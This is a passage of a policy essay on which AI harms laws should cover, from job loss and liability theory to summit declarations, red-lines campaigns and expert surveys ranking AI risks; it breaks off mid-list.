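However, $105 billion of missing wages is a smaller net loss than $105 billion of burnt buildings. Many of the people who would have held these jobs are working elsewhere, so they lose only the difference in pay. Some of the lost income also goes to other people, whereas nobody receives the value of a burnt building. Suppose a company replaces an employee on $70,000 a year with software that does the same work for $10,000, and she finds a job that pays $50,000 and produces $50,000 of value. She loses $20,000 a year, but the company saves $60,000, which it can pass on to shareholders or customers, so society as a whole is $40,000 better off.

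If she finds no work, the company still saves $60,000 but she loses $70,000, so society is $10,000 worse off even before counting the effects of unemployment on her health or family. The time people spend out of work, and the skills they can no longer use, are therefore losses to society. The rest of what workers lose is mainly a transfer to owners and customers. That transfer can be unjust, especially if the owners are already rich, but it is a different kind of harm from a loss to society as a whole.

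This distinction justifies only part of California's definition. The law excludes falls in share prices, which often move wealth between investors. Yet it counts theft, although a thief gains what the victim loses. Legislators treat theft as a harm because it violates someone's rights, and most workers have no legal right to keep a job. The definition therefore depends on existing rights as much as on any calculation of social loss.

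### When rules work better than lawsuits

The economist Steven Shavell set out a standard way to decide which harms need rules in advance. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he compared regulation with the alternative of letting victims sue afterwards. If a company expects to pay for all the harm it causes, it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Lawsuits can then produce the right amount of safety without a regulator. Shavell identified four conditions that affect whether this works:

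- **Knowledge.** A company that understands its risks better than the government does should choose its own precautions, under the threat of a lawsuit. Where the government knows more, it should set rules.
- **Ability to pay.** A company can't lose more than it owns, so lawsuits deter it too weakly from causing harms that exceed its assets.
- **Chance of escaping suit.** Lawsuits deter little if victims are unlikely to sue or to win.
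- **Administrative cost.** Courts spend time on a case only after someone has been harmed, while regulators must check companies that never harm anyone.

The risk of a mass-casualty attack is a strong reason to set rules in advance. If an engineered virus killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion, far more than any AI developer could pay. Administrative costs are also modest, because there are only a few frontier developers to supervise. One argument against advance rules is that developers usually understand their models better than officials do, which may be why legislators have mostly told developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks.

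But the third condition, that a company might escape suit, often favours rules for diffuse harms. Shavell gave three reasons this might happen: the harm may be spread so thinly that no victim finds it worth suing, it may appear years later, or nobody may be able to prove who caused it. All three apply to exhaust from a data centre's turbines. If 100,000 people each suffer $200 of harm, the total is $20 million, but none is likely to hire a lawyer for $200. They could sue as a group, but would still have to connect each illness to the turbines. Biased screening raises a similar problem when applicants never learn why an employer rejected them.

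Shavell's conditions therefore give no general reason to regulate sudden harms while leaving slow ones to the courts. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter very large sudden harms, because nobody could pay the damages, or diffuse harms, because nobody sues.

Job loss fits the theory less neatly. A worker replaced by software usually can't sue, even if she can easily identify the employer and the developer, because the law gives her no claim. Letting her sue for her whole wage would sometimes be a mistake. In the example above, the change saves the company $60,000 and costs the worker $20,000, so society gains $40,000. The company would still make the change if it had to pay her the $20,000 she lost, but not if it had to pay her full $70,000 wage.

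The theory applies better to the loss of training. A company that hires a junior programmer pays for training that later employers will also benefit from. If AI makes it cheaper to do without juniors, each company can save money and hope to recruit experienced people elsewhere. Eventually there may be too few of them. Many companies would have contributed to this loss to society as a whole, and no one could sue over it. Government support for apprenticeships would address it more directly than a duty on AI developers.

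### Whether AI safety should include work

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that the AI safety field focuses too much on harmful content, manipulation and existential risk, when the greatest immediate danger may be the loss of "human agency and economic dignity" at work.

Hazra and colleagues base part of their argument on the economics of saving. In standard theory, people borrow when they are young, save in mid-career and spend their savings in retirement. This works if they can roughly predict what they will earn. If AI makes careers insecure, people have to save more of their income as a precaution, and those with little pay and no access to credit can't protect themselves at all. Hazra and colleagues also compare developers who release poorly tested models to careless drivers with insurance, since other people bear much of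 the cost.

When AI makes a skill abundant, people who sell that skill earn less, while investors, who live on returns from capital, are largely unaffected. Hazra and colleagues conclude that AI companies often behave like "extractive institutions", which concentrate wealth and power in a few hands. They link this to the safety concern about gradual disempowerment, because people who do less of society's work may also have less influence over society.

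Their evidence about jobs is too limited to support the argument. They cite research that found online job posts for writing and coding fell 21% after ChatGPT's release, and posts for image creation fell 17% after image generators appeared. Both figures come from freelance markets, where customers can quickly switch to software. The later payroll studies show that ordinary employers have changed more slowly.

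Some researchers treat unemployment as a possible cause of catastrophe, but not as a catastrophe in itself. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) does not include job loss among the six catastrophic risks he examines, but he uses mass unemployment as an example of a first effect that could lead to political instability and social breakdown.

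Defenders of narrow scope can accept most of what Hazra and colleagues say about work and still object to covering job losses in a frontier law. The Copilot study supports the objection that tests of a single model can't reveal job losses. Experiments had found that AI helps novice programmers most, so a test of the product might have suggested that novices would become more attractive to employers, but companies hired fewer of them. The amount of coding in a job predicted the fall in hiring only in combination with the job's seniority.

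The proposals in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* also fit this reply. They include support for displaced workers, payments to people whose work trains AI models, better detection of AI-generated content, and a wider range of people in policymaking. Most of these belong in tax, training, copyright or labour law, and none is a safety test.

Developers have useful information that other people lack. Brynjolfsson and colleagues needed Anthropic's published data on how people use its model Claude to distinguish jobs where AI replaces human effort from jobs where it assists. Meng and Chen say that employment studies would be more informative if they could include the hours of AI use in each occupation. A law could require large developers to publish such data regularly, with safeguards for users' privacy. It would not have to classify job loss as a catastrophe or make anyone predict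 it before a release. Without such data, it would be difficult to follow the World Internet Conference report's advice to monitor slow effects and adjust early.

### Whether the remedies are arriving

In the United States, legislators have made more progress on proposals to collect information about job losses than on help for workers.

In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would make large companies and federal agencies report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. They would also have to report the positions they had decided not to fill, which Goldman's count of layoffs misses. The bill went to a Senate committee and will expire with the current Congress unless it passes. The House's June 2026 draft on frontier AI also had a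 layoff disclosure rule, which the sponsors later dropped.

Both proposals would rely on companies to explain their own decisions. New York has tried this since March 2025, when it added a question about automation to the form that employers file before a mass layoff. Hundreds of employers filed the form in the first few months, and none cited automation as a cause. A better law might require companies to report facts that are less open to interpretation, such as when they adopted an AI product and how many people they hired in each occupation. Statisticians could then make comparisons like Raymond and Dillon's.

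California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act in 2025. It would have required employers to tell workers when software helped make decisions about them, and stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that October, objecting that its notice rules were unfocused and would cover even innocuous tools.

The veto left workers with less protection from biased or careless management by software, but the act would have done little about job loss. It dealt with software that decides whom to dismiss, but a worker can also lose her job because a manager decides to replace her with AI. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers when AI influences decisions such as hiring and dismissal. It has the same limit, because an employer can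 replace all its workers with AI without discriminating among them.

Older labour laws are poorly suited to this problem because they protect people who lose jobs, and the best evidence so far shows far more clearly that AI is reducing hiring than that it is causing layoffs. Federal law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and unemployment insurance pays people who have recently lost a job. A graduate who cannot find a first job is not covered by the notice rule and usually has too little work history to claim benefits.

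Tax policy has tended to encourage automation. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that American taxes took between 25.5% and 33.5% of the return to labour, but only about 5% of the return to software and equipment after the 2017 tax cuts. In July 2025 Congress restored a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they buy it. An employer choosing between a person and a machine therefore has a tax reason to prefer the machine.

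Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants the government to spend some of the gains from AI on jobs in care, education and public services. He thinks full employment would help workers more than cash payments would, because people with several job offers can demand better pay. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the scale of the losses is no reason to delay helping workers, but its policies, like Sperling's, are still proposals.

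The largest new effort in 2026, RAISE US, came from outside the federal government. The charity began in June with more than $500 million for education and training, and is working first with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. It is also exploring corporate tax changes that would encourage companies to keep people employed. McKinsey expects about 11 million American workers to need new occupations over the next decade, and $500 million would provide about $45 for each of them. Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary who co-founded the group, said in November that she had "almost no confidence" that the federal government would deal with the problem, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026).

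## Summit declarations and whether a narrow agenda wins more signatures

Defenders of narrow scope say that people who disagree about most AI policy can still agree on a short list of extreme outcomes. California's votes on its frontier law were weak evidence for this among legislators, and four international summits allow a separate test among governments. The first two, at Bletchley Park in Britain (November 2023) and in Seoul (May 2024), concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced models. The next two, in Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), concentrated on investment, access and economic growth. If a narrow agenda makes agreement easier, the early declarations should have attracted wider support than the later ones.

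### Which harms the declarations name

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, begins with a wide range of concerns. It notes that AI already affected housing, employment, education, health and justice, and posed significant risks there. It lists human rights, fairness, bias and privacy among the issues that needed attention, all of which it calls "critically important".

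The Bletchley signatories then singled out frontier models. They worried most about deliberate misuse and loss of control in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation. They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The joint agenda at the end of the declaration deals with these frontier risks, and promises shared research and national policies to keep AI safe. But an earlier paragraph covers bias and rights, and some governments might not have accepted the agenda without it, so Bletchley isn't clear evidence that a narrow scope wins more signatures.

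In Seoul, leaders and ministers agreed separate texts. The leaders' declaration, published by the UK government, combines safety with innovation and "inclusivity", and calls for cooperation to protect human rights and privacy and to narrow digital divides. The ministers were more specific about danger, agreeing to work together on "severe risks". These could include a model that helps non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons, or one that evades human oversight, according to The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024). A British press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, emphasises the ministers' plan to work on thresholds for such risks. The ministers' text is the closest any summit came to the lists of risks in American frontier laws.

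The Paris statement has almost the opposite emphasis. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) gives priority to digital divides, market concentration, the future of work and the environment. Its practical measures include a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs and, with the International Energy Agency, an observatory on AI's energy use. It commends the earlier summits for their work on safety but doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. It gives less attention to discrimination than to job loss, referring to human rights and gender equality but never to bias.

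India's declaration covers a similarly wide range of subjects but contains much less about harm. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published on the website of the Indian embassy in Belgrade, has seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to AI. The words "risk", "harm", "safety" and "rights" do not appear in it, while "voluntary" appears ten times. It acknowledges AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources, and it recommends retraining workers but does not mention possible job losses. AI companies separately made voluntary commitments in New Delhi to gather evidence on AI and jobs, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

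### Who signed and who refused

The comparison involves six texts, including a statement on safety testing from a smaller leaders' session at Bletchley. The European Union joined all six.

| Text | Countries, not counting the EU | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley safety-testing statement | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul leaders' declaration | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
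| Seoul ministers' statement | 27 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement | 58 | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration | 89 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Press reports give slightly different totals because some include international organisations and some governments signed late. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year afterwards, bringing the total to 29 countries. The first list from Paris has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, while CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and blocs. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and organisations had endorsed the New Delhi declaration when it was published. Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then raised the total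 to 91. Those 91 are 89 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agricultural development.

The Seoul totals come from *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the ten countries in the leaders' texts, which are the same ten as in Bletchley's *Safety Testing* (2023): Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. None of the 27 ministers in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, came from Brazil, China or Ireland, which had all signed at Bletchley. Ireland's absence probably means little, since the EU took part.

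The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement in Paris. Twycross (2025), a British minister, wrote to another member of the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't deal sufficiently with national security. Britain signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it had no general objection to discussing the environment. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

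The Law Gazette reported that the United States declined to give its reasons. According to CSIS, the United States disliked the statement's focus on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry".

These explanations partly support the case for a narrow scope. If they are accurate, the United States objected partly to the wide range of social concerns, and Britain objected that a text covering so many subjects had neglected security.

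### What four summits can show

The number of countries joining the declarations more than tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi as the texts moved away from catastrophic risk. On a simple count, this contradicts the defenders' prediction that a narrow agenda wins more signatures. But much of the increase reflects who attended. Britain limited its summit to 100 people from about 30 countries, according to CSIS, while Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100. Every country represented at Bletchley joined its declaration, compared with fewer than six in ten in Paris, although a host that invites only 30 countries can choose ones that are likely to agree.

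Counting signatures also gives Monaco the same weight as the United States, where most leading AI developers are based. It may matter more whether the main AI powers agree. By that measure, Bletchley and New Delhi did best, because the United States, Britain and China signed both declarations.

China's choices don't fit the defenders' theory well. It signed the three declarations that covered the widest range of subjects, and none of the three texts that dealt more specifically with testing or severe risks. Two of those three came from small leaders' sessions, which China may not have attended. Its absence from the ministers' statement in Seoul is more significant, but it could have had diplomatic reasons unrelated to the list of harms.

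Changes of government make the American and British decisions even harder to interpret. The Biden administration and Rishi Sunak's Conservative government signed at Bletchley and in Seoul. By the time of the Paris summit, Labour governed Britain and Donald Trump had been back in office for three weeks. His administration might well have refused to sign the Bletchley Declaration too, because it refers to fairness and bias.

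The Trump administration might also have refused a declaration about catastrophe alone. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology director, set out its position in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He described climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions", as critics of broad texts might expect, but he also objected to policy focused on "safety and speculative risks". He added: "We totally reject global governance of AI", an objection that a shorter list of harms would not have answered.

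The United States nevertheless signed in New Delhi a few days later. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may be willing to support voluntary cooperation while opposing international rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Paris statement was also voluntary. EU governments approved it as a non-binding instrument, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). A more important difference may be that the Paris signatories promised to start a UN dialogue on governing AI, which the Indian text doesn't mention. Kratsios criticised the dialogue in New Delhi for its "atmosphere of fear".

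Britain's change of mind is more puzzling, because its objections to the Paris statement should have applied again in New Delhi. The New Delhi declaration is no clearer about global governance and hardly discusses national security. Downing Street denied in 2025 that it was following the Trump administration. But Britain and the United States have made the same choice on all six texts, which makes Birtwistle's doubt about the official explanation more convincing.

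The New Delhi declaration therefore shows that a declaration on many subjects can regain both countries' signatures if it names hardly any harms and requires almost nothing. It is still unknown whether the Trump administration would sign one that named many harms.

The four summits disprove a strong version of the defenders' claim, that only a narrow agenda can attract a large and varied group of governments. They can't show how much scope matters, because the hosts, the guest lists and several governments also changed. The best evidence for the defenders is that 27 countries from several continents agreed in Seoul to work on thresholds for severe risks. That is more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. But the Paris signatories agreed to set up observatories on jobs, which is about as concrete.

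The declarations also don't oblige any country to pass a law or restrict a company, so a signature is poor evidence that the signing government would accept a legal duty, whether narrow or broad.

### The case for a minimum list

Some campaigners argue for starting with a few prohibitions. In September 2025 Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. Its first 200 signatories were prominent politicians and scientists, including ten Nobel laureates. Ressa urged governments to "define what AI should never be allowed to do". Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs one of the three non-profits behind the call, argued that countries can agree on what AI must never do even if they can't yet agree on what they want from it.

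There is a precedent for agreement between rivals in the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union both signed during the Cold War. The Soviet Union then secretly broke the treaty for years, and the treaty had no inspection system that could have caught it. Rivals may therefore find it easier to agree on a minimum list than to enforce one.

However, the call doesn't support the boundary that most frontier laws have drawn. It leaves the choice of red lines to governments, but its suggestions include mass surveillance and AI systems that impersonate people, as well as the design of biological weapons. Mass surveillance takes away people's freedom over years, with no single incident that would meet California's definition. A short list can therefore include gradual harms. Agreement probably depends more on whether governments already want to give something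 up, and many would find mass surveillance much harder to renounce than biological weapons. The call could attract such varied signatories partly because it left the argument over what to renounce for later.

Countries may disagree about what a catastrophe is. SCAI's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, treats both subjects as one problem and expects that it will be hard to agree on the meaning of "catastrophe". It recommends setting warning signs and thresholds in advance for job loss and fake content as well as for dangerous abilities, so that governments act before a gradual problem becomes severe. One of its examples is an irreversible, widespread addiction to a technology for which no single organisation is responsible.

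Specialists in catastrophic risk haven't always kept to sudden events either. *Annex A*, Read's briefing on the debate around the Bletchley summit, summarises the categories of catastrophic risk used by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They include companies' rush to replace human jobs with AI, as well as biological weapons and AI systems that seek power.

### Who sets the agenda

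Britain's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the Bletchley Declaration as recognising a "shared consensus" on AI's opportunities and risks. Critics object that such a consensus includes only the countries a host invites. Three African countries signed at Bletchley: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. None joined the leaders' texts in Seoul. Twelve signed in New Delhi, but not Nigeria or South Africa, which had both signed in Paris.

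Kenya's experience shows why it matters who is invited to the summits. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text to help OpenAI make ChatGPT safer. In May 2024, the week ministers met in Seoul, 97 Kenyan data workers wrote to President Biden that their working conditions amounted to modern slavery. This harm comes from the way companies build AI, so testing the finished model would not reveal it. But a wider agenda hasn't automatically helped these workers. Like the Bletchley Declaration, the Paris and New Delhi declarations don't mention them.

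Another complaint is about who gains from AI. Fortune reported that many people hoped the New Delhi summit would help middle powers prevent a handful of American and Chinese companies from taking most of the benefits. The declaration "takes note" of a voluntary charter on access to AI resources, but it doesn't oblige any company or country to share them. The much larger group of countries that endorsed the text therefore gained little power over the companies that worried them.

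Foreign control is a related concern. In New Delhi, Kratsios offered other countries American chips, data centres and models as a route to "real AI sovereignty". He argued that a focus on speculative risks isolates developing countries from the AI economy. Many developing countries do want faster access to AI, so his argument is more than an excuse for avoiding regulation. But a country that runs its public services on American models may struggle to refuse if the supplier raises its prices or changes its terms. American rules on catastrophic risk don't cover this dependence, and the United States has little reason to propose a rule that would, because it benefits from exporting the technology.

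Although the New Delhi summit was large, critics writing in Tech Policy Press complained that it gave chief executives a roundtable and a place alongside national leaders but gave labour leaders and human rights groups no equivalent. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 and wants to emphasise participation by developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

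### An Indian framework that leaves out both

Some researchers outside the leading AI powers classify AI risks differently. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for classifying AI safety risks in India. The white paper comes mainly from researchers at Ashoka University, so it doesn't represent Indian government policy. It argues that international frameworks often overlook Indian conditions, and that relying on them risks "algorithmic colonization", in which foreign standards determine how people judge Indian systems. Western lists have no category for caste bias, for example.

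The researchers started with cases of harm and grouped them into 37 types of risk, concentrating first on education and lending. Their examples include credit models that are trained on the records of upper-caste city dwellers and give everyone else lower scores, and debt-collection chatbots whose threats and shaming messages push vulnerable borrowers to suicide. Some risks, such as a government teaching tool failing because of poor rural internet connections, hardly feature in debates about frontier models.

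One test of whether a harm counts as a safety risk is whether a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. Biased lending qualifies because a developer could retrain the model on better data. Labour market disruption doesn't, because a better version would not bring the jobs back and might replace even more workers.

Aggarwal and colleagues also exclude possibilities they consider too speculative for India's current systems, including AI that escapes human oversight, a long-term decline in people's ability to reason, and job losses across the economy. They accept that economic models predict such job losses, but say nobody can yet verify them in present deployments. They leave out foreign monopolies too, unless the concentration of power causes an observable incident in a particular Indian system.

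Catastrophic risks are not clearly easier to measure than slow and structural harms, which weakens one argument for starting with them. Researchers in India can already examine loan decisions for bias, but they have no records of a superintelligent system escaping control. By measurement, defenders of frontier rules mean testing what a model can do, such as whether it could help with a biological attack, even though no such attack has happened. Both kinds of evidence are useful, and the choice between them largely determines which harms are listed.

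The framework doesn't apply its boundary consistently. Its detailed list includes the threat to repetitive IT jobs and a model that gives instructions for making harmful biological compounds. More seriously, waiting for evidence from current deployments works badly for irreversible harms. By the time researchers could verify an engineered epidemic, or the disappearance of an occupation's last training programmes, it might be too late to act. The exclusions make sense for a first catalogue of existing harms, but a government would be taking a large gamble if it used them to decide which risks to prepare for.

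### Narrower institutes and a narrower report

Britain narrowed its agenda while the summits were widening theirs. Days after the Paris summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would study serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This fits Britain's complaint that the Paris statement neglected security.

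It also has a practical drawback. The institute tests some leading models before their release, so it is one of the few public bodies that could look for a bias before it spreads to many products. Other regulators can investigate an employer's hiring software, but they usually don't have the same access to the underlying model. The United States later renamed its institute too, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although it still convenes an international network of such institutes, according to Brookings.

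The need for international consensus doesn't explain either decision, because each government could set its own institute's agenda. Britain's reason was about priorities. An institute with a limited staff may do better work on a few dangers than on many, but that is an argument for assigning the work on bias to another body with enough access and expertise. Renaming the institute did not create such a body.

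The International AI Safety Report also narrowed. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2025 edition, which appeared a week before the Paris summit. It had separate sections on market concentration and on the gap between countries in AI research, which both matter a great deal to critics outside the leading AI powers. The 2026 edition has no equivalent sections, and it also dropped bias and the environment.

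Time reported on 3 February 2026 that the United States had withheld its support from the narrower edition of the report. Less than three weeks later, the same administration signed the New Delhi declaration, which covers many subjects and never uses the word "risk". The two decisions aren't perfectly comparable, because an expert assessment is a different kind of document from a summit declaration. But one government made both in the same month, so no change of leadership complicates the comparison, as it does between the summits. The decisions suggest that the Trump administration cared less about how many subjects a text covered than about whether it focused on danger.

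## Studies of expert priorities and of whether catastrophe crowds out other concerns

Governments sign or refuse a declaration for many diplomatic reasons, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of which AI harms specialists consider worst. Some researchers have asked specialists directly. Their answers matter because defenders of a narrow scope often assume that specialists agree on the short list of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Critics claim that attention to catastrophe draws concern away from harms that are already happening, which researchers have only partly tested.

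### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times. After each round, they see the group's answers and the anonymous reasons behind them, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for one famous person to sway the rest, and repeating the questions lets people who misread one correct themselves, so any remaining disagreement is more likely to be genuine.

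The 272 experts came from 37 countries and answered between September and November 2025. Each had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk. Of the 272, 214 finished all three rounds. The researchers invited 826 people from a database or at the suggestion of other participants, and one in five of them completed the survey. They also approached people through professional networks and let people nominate themselves.

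For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was by September 2030, so 20 points meant a 20% chance. They did this once assuming that nobody takes new precautions against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

The table shows the average chance of catastrophe for the five risks the experts rated most severe, and for misaligned AI, which pursues goals that conflict with what people want. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident.

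| Risk | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions | Experts in this field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 84 |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 80 |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% | 68 |
| False information | 13% | 5–10% | 71 |

The dangers that frontier laws cover ranked near the top, but concentration of power scored almost as high as weapons and cyberattacks. The margins of error overlap, from 12% to 25% for concentration of power and from 15% to 28% for weapons, so the study can't show which is the greater risk.

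Slower harms stood out more when the experts assumed some precautions. Only five risks then still had an estimated chance of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons, environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and concentration of power. Discrimination was not among the five most severe risks, and the experts put its chance of catastrophe with precautions between 5% and 10%.

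### What the experts were told to call a catastrophe

These percentages depend on an unusual definition of catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The death threshold is 20,000 times California's. On this scale, an attack that killed 51 people would reach only the middle level, "substantial".

The definition covers slow harms much better than California's, though, because it doesn't require a single incident. Experts could add up losses over five years, and at least one did. That expert doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the five years.

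The same sum makes job loss look like an easy case of catastrophe. If lost wages count, 286,000 missing jobs at $70,000 a year would add up to more than $100 billion in five years, and Goldman's estimates of AI's effect on American jobs are already in the low hundreds of thousands. The scale labels a $100 billion loss "economic collapse", but that is less than 0.1% of what the world produces in a year. An expert who went by the dollar figure would have given a much higher probability than one who went by the label.

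Discrimination faced a harder test when experts judged it as unequal treatment rather than by its cost, because it then had to amount to systemic oppression on a global scale. "Apartheid-like conditions" were one level lower, the same level as a financial loss of $100 million, though few people would consider those equally bad. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching a threshold than a gradual social change. The low rating for discrimination may therefore reflect the rating scale as much as the experts' view of the harm.

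### How far the experts agreed

Each expert estimated severity only for risks in their own field. Mostly different people rated inequality and weapons, so comparing the two risks partly means comparing two groups of specialists. If one field attracts more worried people, its risk will look worse. The figure for environmental harm is especially uncertain because only 34 experts claimed expertise in that area.

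In one question, all the experts chose the three risks from the full list that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power (23.5%), large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (both 21.6%). Random choice would have given each risk 12.5%.

Almost three-quarters of the experts therefore left weapons and cyberattacks out of their top three. Overlapping categories exaggerate the disagreement, since someone worried about engineered viruses could have chosen either "weapons" or "dangerous capabilities". But even if nobody chose both, fewer than half chose either. Adding misaligned AI might produce a majority, but that would still fall far short of agreement that these dangers belong in a category of their own.

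The experts' severity estimates differed most in how much probability they gave the worst outcomes. An average of 18% could mean that everyone said roughly 18%, or that half said 2% and half said 34%. The experts agreed more about responsibility. For nearly all 24 risks, they held the developers of general-purpose models and the governments and other bodies that regulate AI highly or primarily responsible. This counts against the argument that developers should deal with a few extreme dangers and leave the rest to others.

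It doesn't refute that argument, because the question combined three things: whether someone ought to lead, whether they have the skills to help, and whether they contribute to the harm. A developer could score highly for skill alone. One expert also dissented on discrimination, arguing that a company held responsible for every knife crime would sell blunt knives. The research team's own summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that guardrails on models may not be enough for structural problems, which may also need competition policy and labour protections. Defenders of narrow scope could cite this to support leaving such problems to other laws, provided those laws are passed.

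The sample is also geographically skewed. Of the experts whose region is recorded, 79% were from North America or Europe, three were from Latin America and two were from Africa. The published results are not broken down by region or profession, and two Africans would be too few for a meaningful comparison. The answers might have been different elsewhere, since the Indian researchers' list included caste bias and left out escaping AI.

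The probabilities are probably too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. Both are reasons to distrust a figure such as 18%, but they apply to estimates about weapons as much as to estimates about concentration of power.

Other surveys show signs of the same division. One respondent to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) thought the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was that it came from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", which is close to Kasirzadeh's theory. In a survey reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development.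 They could want this because they fear for jobs, human survival, or both, so the result is evidence of alarm more than of agreement on which risks to prioritize.

Some of the disagreement may shrink as evidence arrives. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, which has interviewed many AI researchers and executives. On extinction and on jobs, opposing guests disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, such as whether displaced workers will find new jobs without government help. They seldom disputed present facts. Disputes about AI companions were more about values, such as whether a bond with a chatbot is a human good at all.

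Koçak and colleagues also found that 82% of the pairs of hopeful and fearful conclusions about extinction contradicted each other, but only 37% of the pairs about jobs did. Someone who expects AI to make companies more productive and someone who expects it to ruin clerks' livelihoods can both be right. Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, but the result suggests that the debate about jobs is less polarised than the debate about extinction, which should make jobs easier to legislate on.

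### Whether the same precautions would work

Even if experts disagree about which harms are worst, a law could cover several of them with little extra effort if the same precautions worked against all of them. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists whether the same precautions work against different harms. The paper is dated 14 November 2024, the same day as the first draft of the EU code, when discrimination was still on the code's mandatory list.

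The specialists worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction, or discrimination. They considered 27 measures and said whether each would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias. Three measures did well against all four:

- Reporting incidents and sharing security information: between 70% and 91% agreed that this would work, depending on the risk.
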